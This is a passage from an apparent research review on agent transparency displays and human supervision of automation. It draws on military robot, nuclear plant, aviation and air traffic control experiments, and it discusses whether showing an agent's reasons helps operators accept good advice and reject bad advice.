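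Live displays and explanations differ more in how they are used than in what they contain, since the same reason can serve either purpose. The distinction still helps a designer decide what to leave off a busy screen. Systems that learn need both because, as Endsley points out, developers may update them every day, week or month. A live display can show changed behaviour as it happens, and explanations can help people revise what they expect.

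Researchers disagree about how much of this belongs on a live display. The National Academies committee cites an argument that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an agent's performance as it works. On this view, they should learn about the agent in training and briefings beforehand, or in reviews afterwards. This seems right for the agent's general behavior, but an operator can't learn from a briefing that the current wind forecast is three hours old.

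Endsley illustrates transparency with the Boeing 737 Max 8 and its MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Before the crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. Pilots in that position need to know immediately that the software is acting and that the aircraft's two sensors disagree. An explanation of the control logic would be useful in training but would take far too long to absorb in the cockpit.

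Endsley uses a process called SA-Oriented Design to decide what belongs on the display. Designers find out what people need to know through goal-directed task analysis, apply a set of design principles, and test the result by measuring situation awareness. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley calls for automated systems to display their mode and limits prominently and to support transfers of control between machine and person.

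Endsley has applied the process to automated driving in a Tesla. The principles imply that the display should make it obvious to the driver whether the car is steering or only controlling its speed. It should also show whether the car has detected the lane markings, and warn the driver before the car reaches a stretch where they disappear. A driver has no time to read an explanation for braking while the car brakes, but could use it after the trip.

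### The squad member experiments

Three US military research programmes tested the effects of displaying more of an agent's workings. In one, people monitored the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for soldiers on foot.

Boyce and colleagues divided 45 students into three groups of 15. One group saw icons for the state of four resources, such as the robot's battery and communications. The second group also saw zones that could harm or help the robot, such as rough ground or areas under shelling. The third group saw all of this plus the robot's projected resources and its uncertainty. Everyone answered eight questions repeatedly over six scenarios.

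More information made little difference on questions that every group already had enough information to answer. On the four such questions that Boyce and colleagues compared, the groups averaged 78%, 78% and 76%. An overall statistical test found a difference, but follow-up comparisons didn't show which groups differed. Adding projections and uncertainty to the zones also made no significant difference.

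The groups differed most when asked why the robot's resources had fallen. The group with only status icons scored 31%, compared with 86% for those who also saw the zones and 79% for those who saw everything. The icons-only display didn't contain the answer, so Boyce and colleagues left this question out of their main comparison. The gap shows only that people can report information they were shown.

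The projections also had little chance to help, because none of the questions were about what would happen next. The questions covered details such as which resources were currently green and how many hazard zones were visible.

*Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), a later experiment, did ask people to predict the robot's future state. Each participant used four displays while watching for threats. One display showed SAT level 1 alone, a second showed levels 1 and 2, a third showed all three levels, and a fourth showed all three levels plus uncertainty.

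Projections helped this time. People predicted the robot's state better with all three levels than with level 1 alone or with levels 1 and 2. They also understood the robot's reasons better with all three levels than with levels 1 and 2, even though both displays gave those reasons. Seeing where a plan leads may help people understand why the agent chose it. If so, information at one SAT level can also support awareness at another.

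Showing uncertainty as well brought no further benefit. Trust was highest with all three levels and fell slightly, though not significantly, when the display added uncertainty. Workload didn't differ between the displays. The differences in awareness were modest, since the choice of display explained only about 6% of the variation in how well people understood the robot's reasons.

### When one more fact made things worse

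*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports the RoboLeader experiments, in which participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment. An agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes, some of them wrong. Participants also had to look for threats, which kept them busy.

One group learned only that RoboLeader recommended a change. A second group also got a reason, such as dense fog ahead. The third group got the reason and how old the report behind it was, such as one hour old.

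When people could see conditions only on their current route, those given reasons for RoboLeader's recommendations accepted fewer bad ones and chose better routes, without reporting a higher workload. People who were also shown the age of the report performed about as well as those given no reasons. Both of these groups reported more trust in RoboLeader than the group given only reasons.

Participants had to work out for themselves what the age of a report meant. Fog reported an hour ago may have cleared or thickened, and the operator can't tell from "1 hour" whether RoboLeader allowed for this. A separate paper, *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect On Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), linked the ambiguous information to greater effort and more complacency. A message such as "fog likely to have cleared by now" might have worked better, though the experiments didn't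 test one.

In a second experiment, where people could see conditions on both the current and proposed routes, RoboLeader's reasons had little overall effect on complacency. Differences between people mattered more. When the display included reasons, people who had rated themselves as prone to complacency did worse than those who hadn't.

This suggests that information about the work can partly replace information about the agent. Someone who can see that a route is dangerous doesn't need to know why RoboLeader proposed it. The evidence is indirect, because it comes from comparing two separate experiments. A designer who can show either the route's hazards or the agent's reasons should probably start with the hazards.

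### Accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones

The base-defence experiments most closely resembled supervising a decision agent. A simulated agent proposed plans for a mixed team of unmanned vehicles, and participants decided which to carry out. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which college students worked with basic information about each plan (level 1), with reasons added (levels 1 and 2), or with projections and uncertainty added too (all three levels).

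| Change to the display | Correct acceptance of the agent's advice | Correct rejection of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adding reasons | +11% | +12% |
| Then adding projections and uncertainty | +2% | +14% |

Showing the agent's reasons helped people accept good advice about as much as it helped them reject bad advice. Showing its projections and uncertainty mostly helped people reject bad advice, which is the main reason to have a supervisor. A study that combined accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice into one score could easily miss this benefit, especially if the agent was rarely wrong.

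Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload. But they added projections and uncertainty together, so their results don't show which helped. In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) added them one at a time in a similar base-defence task. They compared a display of levels 1 and 2 with displays of all three levels, with and without uncertainty. People performed best with all three levels and uncertainty, again without extra workload, but they took longer to respond. The better performance may be worth the delay when planning a patrol, but may not be when an advisory expires in 30 seconds.

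Showing uncertainty seems to have helped in base defence but not with the squad member. One possible reason is that base-defence participants had to choose between plans, and information about uncertainty is most useful when someone has to make a choice. Participants in the squad member study mainly had to keep track of the robot. Another possible reason is that the robot's uncertainty appeared as faint halos around icons, while the base-defence displays relied on text and simple charts. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

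People's opinions of a display were a poor guide to whether it helped them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated one of these vehicle-management interfaces and found that performance improved when the display showed uncertainty, though usability appeared to fall. According to Bhaskara, Mercado and colleagues found instead that usability ratings rose. A team that chose its display based on users' preferences might remove the information that helps users reject a bad plan.

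### The same information at different levels

It is tempting to combine these results into a rule such as "show all three levels". But researchers don't agree on what belongs at each level:

| Information | Where researchers put it |
|---|---|
| The agent's goals | Level 1 in the SAT model, level 2 in SAFE-AI |
| Hazards around the robot | Level 2 in the first squad member experiment, level 1 in the later one |
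| The agent's past performance | Both level 2 and level 3 in the original SAT report |
| The age of a report | Extra level 2 reasoning in RoboLeader, but an example of level 3 in the original SAT report |
| Uncertainty | Part of level 3 for Mercado and colleagues, a separate addition for Stowers and colleagues |

Some of this reflects a real ambiguity. "Identify the boat" describes what the program is doing, but it is also the reason the program sends a drone. Past performance can explain why the program chose drone B and also help predict whether B will succeed.

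The inconsistency makes the experiments hard to compare. Two studies can both report the effect of adding level 2 information when one added a map of hazards and the other a sentence about fog. If only one finds a benefit, the cause could be the kind of information, its format, the task or the questions. The National Academies committee found that the information in transparency studies varied widely, and called for research on which types are most valuable in real time.

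Another problem is that the squad member and base-defence studies always added higher levels of information to lower ones, so the displays with projections also had reasons and more information overall. None tested showing the proposed action and its expected result without the reasons, although Chen and colleagues had suggested that this could be enough for an operator in a hurry.

Researchers could avoid both problems by naming the exact information they add and testing each piece separately. For the drone proposal, one group could see that A has no night camera, another could see B's arrival time and range, and a third could see all of this. The researchers would include some proposals based on an expired no-fly zone and others in which the drone would arrive too late, and count how many of each kind each group rejected.

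## Does showing more of an agent's workings improve supervision?

Showing more of an agent's workings seems to help people who have to accept or reject its proposals, but there is much less evidence that it helps people who only monitor the agent.

This pattern comes from *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, in which Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 studies that compared displays showing more or less about an agent. They sorted the studies by what the participants had to do:

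| Participants' job | Studies | Performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in three studies, no effect in one; response times varied | No change | Only one study, with a gain on SAGAT but not on SART |
| Supervising, and stepping in when needed | 5 | Mostly better, with one clear exception | Mostly lower, but higher in one study | Gains in some experiments, no effect in others |
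| Only monitoring | 6 | Very little data | Mixed | Mixed |

The result for proposals matters most to the air traffic controller, whose job is to respond to advisories. None of those studies found that fuller displays increased workload, even though people had more to read. One possible reason is that people who can see an agent's reasons don't have to reconstruct them from memory.

Most of the positive results for supervision come from two research groups, one studying nuclear plants and the other drones. In the drone studies, the aircraft reported to the operator what it could do by itself. For example, it might follow the flight path and prompt the operator to control its height and speed. This improved operators' awareness and lowered their workload.

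People in the monitoring studies watched a simulated squad robot, a self-driving car or an automated wingman but had no decisions to make about it, so there was little performance to measure. Only one of the six studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no differences.

The review has important limits. Twelve of the 17 studies used non-experts, typically students, and only nine measured awareness. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Many studies reported too few statistics for van de Merwe and colleagues to average their effects, so the review mostly counts how many found a benefit. In such a count, a small study that narrowly missed statistical significance can look the same as one that found nothing.

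### Three experiments in a nuclear simulator

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) is the clear exception among the supervising studies. It reports three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, which are among the most realistic in the review.

In the first two experiments, the automation consisted of many small functions, each controlling or protecting one part of the plant. For example, an interlock might keep a valve shut while the pressure is too high. An operator who can't see the interlock may not understand why the valve won't open. The transparent displays showed this automatic activity next to the component it affected. Separate screens gave more detail about controllers and automatic programs.

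Operators with these displays responded faster to minor and major upsets. They also detected more plant deviations, achieved more of their goals (such as completing a start-up sequence), and rated the work as less complex.

The effect on awareness was less consistent. In the first experiment, the system told operators what equipment had failed but not why, and their self-rated awareness didn't improve. In the second, self-rated awareness improved when verbal messages gave both the failure and its cause. These ratings came from SART, so they may partly reflect operators' confidence.

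In the third experiment, a single program carried out the procedures for starting the whole plant from cold, while operators monitored it and stepped in if something interrupted it. Some operators worked out what the program was doing from the plant's readings. Others had extra displays showing which part of the sequence was running, any alerts, the list of actions to take, and what the program had already done.

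The extra displays made no difference to awareness, workload, self-rated performance or how many goals operators achieved. Operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the transparency principle from single components to agents.

An operator who can already see what the program has done may have less need to check it, so less checking isn't necessarily bad. Airline pilots in another of the reviewed studies also checked proposed diversions less when the display was more transparent. But noticing fewer deviations is a loss, because finding them is a large part of the operator's job.

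There are several possible explanations for this result:

- **Divided attention.** The operators had to watch both the plant and the program, and the new displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant. This fits the missed deviations. The operators didn't report a higher workload, but people can look in the wrong place without feeling busier.
- **Separate screens.** The information about the program was on its own displays, away from the pumps and valves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the first two experiments also used some separate screens.
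- **Missing reasons.** The displays seem to have shown mainly what the program was doing and would do, with little about why. This might explain why awareness didn't improve. It is a weaker explanation for the missed deviations, since the first experiment improved performance without giving reasons.
- **The operator's role.** Someone trying to open a valve has a question that a note about the interlock answers. Someone watching a program start a plant may have no particular question, so a running account of its actions is less useful. On this view, the third experiment resembled the monitoring studies, which also found little benefit.

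Divided attention and the operator's role seem the most plausible explanations, but the studies can't separate them because the third experiment changed the automation, the displays and the job at once. A better test would keep the plant-wide program and show the same information either beside the components or on a separate screen. Eye tracking could show whether operators looked at the plant less when they used the separate screen.

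In some cases, it may be better to show nothing. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, give the example of electronic stability control, which silently corrects a car's skids and saves thousands of lives a year. A driver gains little from watching it work. Boeing also kept its MCAS software out of pilots' view, and asked the regulator to leave it out of their manual. When a sensor failed, pilots had to counteract a system they knew nothing about. Hiding automation therefore seems reasonable only if people will never have to correct it, which is hard to guarantee in advance.

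### Two meta-analyses that seem to disagree

*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) combined a much larger set of experiments. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites it among the evidence that transparency can help people use automation more accurately without slowing them down or adding to their workload.

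Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a more sceptical conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*. According to Rajabiyazdi, Sargent and colleagues covered 81 studies but didn't specify a basis for comparing them. Rajabiyazdi found 46 eligible experiments and sorted them by how many types of information each added to the display. One analysis pooled ten studies that added only one type. Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that the result doesn't establish that transparency improves task performance on average in comparable studies.

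Both findings can be right. Failing to establish a benefit doesn't show that there is none. Ten studies can easily miss a benefit that 81 would detect, especially if the effect varies a lot between systems.

Suppose that showing more improves performance by 0.3 standard deviations on average, but the true effect varies between systems with a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that each experiment measures the effect in its own system with a standard error of 0.35. With k experiments, the standard error of the average is:

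√(0.5² + 0.35²) / √k

The same underlying facts would produce a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.43 with 81 experiments, which clearly shows a benefit, but about −0.08 to 0.68 with ten, which is inconclusive.

In this made-up example, transparency would make performance worse in about 27% of systems, even though it helps on average. A designer cares about the effect in one particular system and can't determine it from an average over many others.

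The two meta-analyses also differ in what they count as a benefit. Rajabiyazdi's analysis covered task performance, while Sargent and colleagues also looked at trust, workload and awareness. A display could help people use advice more accurately without improving the task's final result.

Neither meta-analysis is conclusive. Rajabiyazdi had not yet checked for publication bias, which would tend to make transparency look better than it is. Some studies were also left out because they reported incomplete data, and only one of the ten required highly skilled participants.

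Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic parts with help from a machine-learning model. The display gave the model's reasons as a chart of the most influential sensor features, as decision rules, or as both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that giving reasons improved performance, trust, workload or decisions about when to rely on the model. With 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

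### Why acceptance rates can mislead

A display can increase how often people accept advice without helping them catch mistakes. Suppose three controllers each receive 100 advisories, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong:

| Controller | Correct advisories accepted | Wrong advisories accepted | Acceptance rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 82% | 88 |
| B | 74 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 82% | 76 |
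| C | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 |

A and B have the same acceptance rate, but A stops eight wrong advisories and B stops only two. C makes the most correct decisions of the three but provides no oversight. When the agent is usually right, the total number of correct decisions can therefore be as misleading as the acceptance rate. Researchers need to report separately how often people accept correct advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

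Tatasciore and colleagues compared two displays in an experiment with 131 students. For each mission, a program recommended one of two unmanned vehicles, and participants had 25 seconds to choose between them. The program was right 75% of the time. Everyone completed 100 missions with a basic display, which showed how much weight the program gave to arrival time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. They completed another 100 with a fuller display, which also showed which vehicle the program rated better on each factor and how conditions such as rain had changed its estimates.

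The fuller display contained evidence of the program's mistakes. For example, if the program had overlooked rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the program's graph. A participant who compared the two could see that something was wrong.

With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct advice, but they didn't reject any more of the wrong advice. They also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the program more. Accepting more good advice saves time and fuel, but for a controller, accepting a bad turn is far worse than rejecting a good one.

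The usual statistics can obscure this difference. Researchers often calculate sensitivity (d′), which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and bias (c), which measures how inclined they are to agree:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice that people accept, F is the share of wrong advice they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose H rises from 80% to 88% while F stays at 30%. Sensitivity rises from 1.37 to 1.70, which looks like better judgement, and bias moves from −0.16 to −0.33, which means a stronger tendency to agree. Both measures change even though the person accepts the same share of wrong advice as before.

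Tatasciore and colleagues found this combination of higher sensitivity and more bias towards agreeing, and they warn that transparency may lead people to rely too much on wrong advice. People in their study didn't accept more wrong advice than before, but the paper cites a 2021 study by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency did make people worse at rejecting it. Mercado and colleagues found the opposite in their base-defence experiment, where showing projections and uncertainty mostly helped people reject bad plans. So across broadly similar tasks, showing more made people better at catching the agent's mistakes in one study, no better in another and worse in a third.

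### What makes people check the reasons?

One likely explanation for these differences is that people don't always check the information they get. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants knew how reliable the program was. Greater transparency helped them reject wrong advice when the program was less reliable, but not when it was highly reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people may not have examined the reasons closely when they expected the advice to be right.

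Transparency may not solve the automation conundrum, because people have less reason to study an agent's explanations as the agent improves. The explanations may therefore help least with the rare errors that a supervisor is there to catch.

Telling people when to be careful doesn't seem to be enough to improve their decisions. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, a similar experiment with unmanned vehicles, some participants got a message whenever their trust seemed inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The fuller display improved decisions, but adding the message didn't improve them further.

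A display can also show how confident the agent is in each piece of advice. In the 2024 experiment, about half the participants saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant 90% and 60%. When the program was only somewhat confident, these participants rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and low confidence didn't make the program's reasons any more useful.

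Confidence information worked better in a 2006 study of aircraft icing by McGuirl and Sarter, where it made pilots less likely to follow inaccurate advice. Low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it. A label of 60% confidence is much harder to use, because the advice is still more likely to be right than wrong. A confidence label therefore seems most useful when it separates good advice from bad fairly sharply, because otherwise the operator still has to find the error.

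Checking also takes time. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. People used the advice less accurately when they had only 12 seconds. Transparency helped overall, but it didn't offset the harm from having less time. The fuller display would probably help the controller with 30 seconds to answer, but the controller would still need enough time to check the advice.

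Warning people about an agent's weaknesses beforehand may not change how much they trust it. In *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) had participants watch a simulated machine-learning model perform a simple visual task, and told some of them about a bias in its performance. The warning didn't affect how much people trusted the model or how their brains responded to its errors, which suggests that they formed their trust mainly by watching it perform. But the participants made no decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a warning would help an operator reject bad advice.

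Most of these experiments used students or laypeople, whose motivation may differ from that of professionals. Tatasciore and colleagues note that experiments with experts in plant control, ship navigation and automated driving have generally found better performance with transparency. But many of those experts were supervising or monitoring a system, so these experiments are weaker evidence of how often people catch wrong advice.

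### Showing the reasons while taking control

*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), a US Army study, examined both what the automation showed pilots and whether they could refuse its help. In a simulator, 24 experienced Army aviators had to respond to warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on target and manage fuel, all at the same time. When a computer model estimated that a pilot had too much to do, the automation could take over one of these jobs and hand it back when the workload fell.

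The aviators worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions. In two of them, a panel showed their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would act, while in the other two the panel was hidden. Within each pair, the automation suggested a change and left the decision to the aviator in one condition (a voluntary handoff), and made the change itself in the other (a forced handoff).

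Vogl and colleagues concluded that the panel increased workload and harmed awareness. They recommend hiding it by default and using voluntary handoffs. The average results support the second recommendation much better than the first:

| Average result | Hidden panel, forced | Hidden panel, voluntary | Visible panel, forced | Visible panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGAT understanding (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
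| SAGAT projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Radio task score | 48 | 62 | 41 | 77 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

With the panel visible, the aviators were much better at projecting what would happen next, multitasked more efficiently, and responded better to the warning lights. Their understanding was somewhat worse, and their workload ratings hardly changed. The understanding scores are therefore the main reason to hide the panel.

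The contradiction seems to come from how Vogl and colleagues interpreted their combined scores. They reversed the sign of the performance measures so that higher numbers meant more workload, which makes an efficient pilot's score more negative. Their combined awareness score also gave projection a negative weight. A higher awareness score with the panel hidden therefore goes with worse projection, though they interpreted it as better.

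The benefit of voluntary handoffs is clearer. Averaged over both displays, pilots scored about 0.84 on understanding when they decided on the handoffs and 0.64 when the automation did. They also did much better on the radio task when the decision was theirs. Part of the gain in understanding may come from one question, which asked which jobs had recently been automated. A pilot who had pressed the switch would find that easier to remember. But knowing who is doing what is part of teamwork awareness, so the gain isn't just an artefact of the test.

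The study didn't measure how many of the automation's bad decisions pilots caught, so it can't show whether the panel would help them catch such decisions. The panel also let pilots adjust how the automation made its decisions, so the benefits may have come partly from this extra control. Still, pilots' understanding was lowest when they could see the automation's reasons but couldn't refuse its actions, which suggests that designers should consider who makes the decision as well as how much the display reveals.

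## Does an ecological display help people judge a machine-learning adviser?

Most of the advisers in the experiments so far followed fixed rules or a script. MAHALO, a European research project that ended in 2022, gave air traffic controllers advice from models that had learned from data. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the European Commission's record of the project, describes the project's starting question as whether an AI adviser should solve problems the way the controller does, be transparent to the controller, or both.

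The first property is conformance with the controller's own choices, and the second is transparency. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, gave the four combinations nicknames:

| | Controller doesn't understand why | Controller understands why |
|---|---|---|
| Advice differs from the controller's choice | "Stupid AI" | "Peculiar AI" |
| Advice matches the controller's choice | "Confusing AI" | "Perfect AI" |

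The two properties can partly replace each other. A controller hardly needs reasons for a turn they were about to make, but an unfamiliar turn may look like a mistake if it is unexplained. Relying on conformance is a problem because an adviser is most useful when it finds something better than the controller would have.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

An earlier project, MUFASA, tested conformance without building an adviser. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes the experiment, in which sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand. They used a simplified solution space diagram that showed safe and unsafe headings at the aircraft's current speed. A few weeks later, they faced the same conflicts with help from what they believed was automation. Half the advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half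 replayed a colleague's different but workable one. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the waypoints, and the controllers reported afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own solutions.

Controllers accepted 75% of their own solutions and 57% of their colleagues', and they answered their own about a second faster. But this means that they rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a project page, puts the number at 61.)

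Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for the reason in experiments with fourteen Swedish controllers. The explanation that best fit their results was inconsistency in the controllers' own choices. When the controllers solved one conflict four times, ten of them followed the same general pattern every time, such as always sending one aircraft behind the other. They were less consistent about details such as which way to turn and by how much. Controllers may therefore not want a replay of a solution they chose earlier.

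A bias against machines could also explain the rejections, but the evidence is too thin to tell. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, whether the researchers attributed them to a colleague or to automation. Some admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with.

Nine trainees used both the simplified diagram and the full one. They accepted about the same share of advisories with each, although they preferred the full one and felt it made the reasons for the advice easier to understand. The researchers point out that the full diagram gives a better view of the traffic but does not necessarily explain why the adviser chose one safe turn over another.

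Neither project measured whether controllers could catch bad advice. The researchers told controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though not always in the best way, and encouraged them to look for solutions they liked better, so a rejection expressed a preference. More worryingly, the Shannon controllers accepted 75% of advisories in busy traffic but only 57% in quiet traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate the advice. That seems plausible, although the busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts.

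### Two learned advisers and one built by hand

MAHALO replaced the replays with three kinds of adviser, described in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022). Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand to provide training data.

The group adviser was a convolutional neural network, a kind of model often used to classify images. It was trained on small pictures of the solution space diagram, each labelled with what a controller had done, such as "turn aircraft A 11 to 15 degrees to the right". Given a picture of a conflict, it output the best-fitting label. The Italian version was trained on 720 solutions and the Swedish version on 1,296, including the Italian ones.

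Because the network used pictures of the diagram, it and the controller worked from the same view of the constraints. But an error in the data behind the diagram, such as a false aircraft position, would mislead them both.

The optimal adviser ignored the controllers' preferences. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns from a score, which here penalised losses of separation and detours. Most of its knowledge of flying came from an existing formula that treats aircraft as if they repel one another and are attracted to their destinations. The program learned the formula's settings, mainly how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to act.

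The personal adviser was supposed to be a separate neural network for each controller, but each controller had solved each scenario only six times, and networks trained on so little data were unstable. The researchers instead looked for patterns in each person's solutions and built 34 personal models by hand. Linköping University, one of the partners, calls this "conventional data analysis". In an earlier study with twelve novices, personal networks had predicted people's choices better than a network trained on the whole group, and had worked best for people who were consistent. Most of the MAHALO controllers were inconsistent in which aircraft they turned, which way they turned them, and how much room they left.

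The most personalized advice in the trial therefore involved no machine learning. This hardly affects what the trial shows about how people respond to advice that suits them, but it leaves open whether a model could learn one controller's style from a realistic amount of data.

### The trial in Italy and Sweden

Thirty-four controllers took part in the main trial, four to six weeks after the first session. The analysis covered 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, because two had faulty data. Software handled the routine work, detected conflicts and proposed a new heading for one aircraft. Each controller saw two conflicts nine times each, once for every combination of the three advisers and three displays:

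- a line showing the proposed heading
- the line and the solution space diagram
- the line, the diagram and a text explanation, which included how far apart the adviser aimed to keep the two aircraft

Controllers could accept the advisory, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way, or change its altitude instead. Only the Swedish controllers could reject it outright and work with the other aircraft. After each response, the simulator paused while the controllers rated how far they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution, and how well they understood it.

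Which advice they agreed with most depended on the site and the conflict:

| Site and conflict | Separation the optimal adviser aimed for | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimal |
| Italy, B | 7.7 nautical miles | Depended on the display |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 nautical miles | Personal and optimal |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 nautical miles | Personal and group |

Part of the reason is that the "optimal" adviser differed between the two countries. In Italy it proposed a small turn 20 seconds into the run. In Sweden, where the researchers had given it different options to choose from, it waited more than a minute and a half and then aimed for about twice the required separation. The personal models were also unreliable. For conflict A in Italy, controllers rated the optimal advice as more like their own solution than the advice meant to imitate them. They also agreed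 more with the optimal advice, so they may well have favoured advice that matched their preferences even where the models' labels were misleading.

Showing more information on the display had no significant overall effect on anything the researchers measured. For conflict B in Italy, agreement with the group adviser rose as the display showed more, while agreement with the personal and optimal advisers fell. Controllers tended to respond slightly worse to fuller displays, the opposite of what Westin and colleagues had expected.

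The trial wasn't a very demanding test of the displays, however. The conflicts involved only two aircraft, and controllers saw each conflict many times. With only the heading line, about three-quarters of the Swedish ratings of understanding for personal advisories were already 5 or 6 out of 6, which left little room for improvement. The ratings also measured only how well controllers felt they understood, and nobody tested whether they were right.

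### Why showing more can lower acceptance

Westin and colleagues think that the fuller displays made it easier for controllers to see that they disagreed with the adviser. Suppose a controller likes to leave 7 nautical miles between aircraft and the adviser aims for 10.5. A heading line alone doesn't make this difference obvious. The fuller display includes a diagram that shows the proposed heading well clear of the forbidden zone, and text that gives the 10.5 miles. The controller can see that the turn is larger than they would like, and reduces it.

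To check this, the researchers split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to the optimal adviser's target. The closer half generally responded as well or better when the display showed more, while the other half generally responded worse. For conflict B in Sweden, with the fullest display, the closer half changed the separation by a median of 1.05 nautical miles and the other half by 3.24.

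The statistical support for this is moderate at best. Seven measures, four site-and-conflict pairs and three displays give 84 possible comparisons between the halves. We would expect about four to be significant by chance, but eleven were, one of them in the opposite direction. The researchers also chose the split after noticing that controllers' separation preferences fell into two clusters. The explanation still seems likely, because people who can see an adviser's target would probably consider whether they like it.

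Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency is meant to help people make an informed decision about the advice, which may mean accepting less of it. Chen and colleagues had made the same point about trust when they proposed the SAT model.

### Was any of the advice unsafe?

An ecological display apparently does not help people judge a machine-learning adviser. The optimal adviser aimed to keep aircraft between 6.6 and 10.7 nautical miles apart, always more than the required 5. The personal and group advisers imitated controllers who had been instructed to keep aircraft separated, and Westin and colleagues describe no deliberately faulty advisories. A controller who accepted every advisory would probably have kept every pair of aircraft safely apart.

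Controllers' changes therefore mostly reflected personal preference. A controller who cuts a planned separation from 10.5 miles to about 7 is replacing one safe solution with another. The trial suggests that people notice advice that doesn't suit them, but it can't show whether they would notice dangerous advice.

The same display might help with both. If the text gave a target of 3.5 miles, every controller would presumably object. But the text could look reassuring if the adviser had the wrong position for one of the aircraft.

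Conformance looks less helpful for oversight than transparency. Cocchioni and colleagues concluded that personalised advice with little transparency brought the greatest benefits, since transparency isn't required "as long as the system is doing the right thing". But in their scheme, "the right thing" means what the controller would have done. The scheme has no category for wrong advice, which a supervisor is there to detect. In a thesis, Westin warns that a conformal system can influence acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs.

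An adviser that imitates the controller and the controller are also poor checks on each other. Suppose a controller's first idea is unsafe in one conflict in 500, and the controller accepts advice whenever it matches that idea. If the adviser is unsafe equally often but for unrelated reasons, both will be unsafe in only one conflict in 250,000. If the adviser imitates the controller perfectly, it will repeat all the controller's mistakes, and the controller will accept unsafe advice in one conflict in 500. Radar and broadcast positions are useful together because their errors, too, have unrelated causes.

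The timing of advice involves a similar trade-off. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving advice before operators have decided what to do. Early advice is probably easier to accept, but it also encourages operators to anchor on it instead of working out their own solution.

The project's researchers also suggest that advisers should optimise their solutions rather than purely imitate controllers, take account of the controller's preferences where possible, and explain any departure from those preferences. One option is to let controllers set the separation they prefer, which would presumably have to stay above the legal minimum. This seems useful for oversight as well as comfort. If the adviser already leaves as much room as the controller likes, a remaining disagreement is more likely to mean that something is wrong.

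A trial of oversight would need some unsafe advisories, both in the controller's own style and in an unfamiliar one. Those in the controller's own style would be the most informative, because the familiar style gives the controller a reason to trust them.

### Putting the agent's limits on the display

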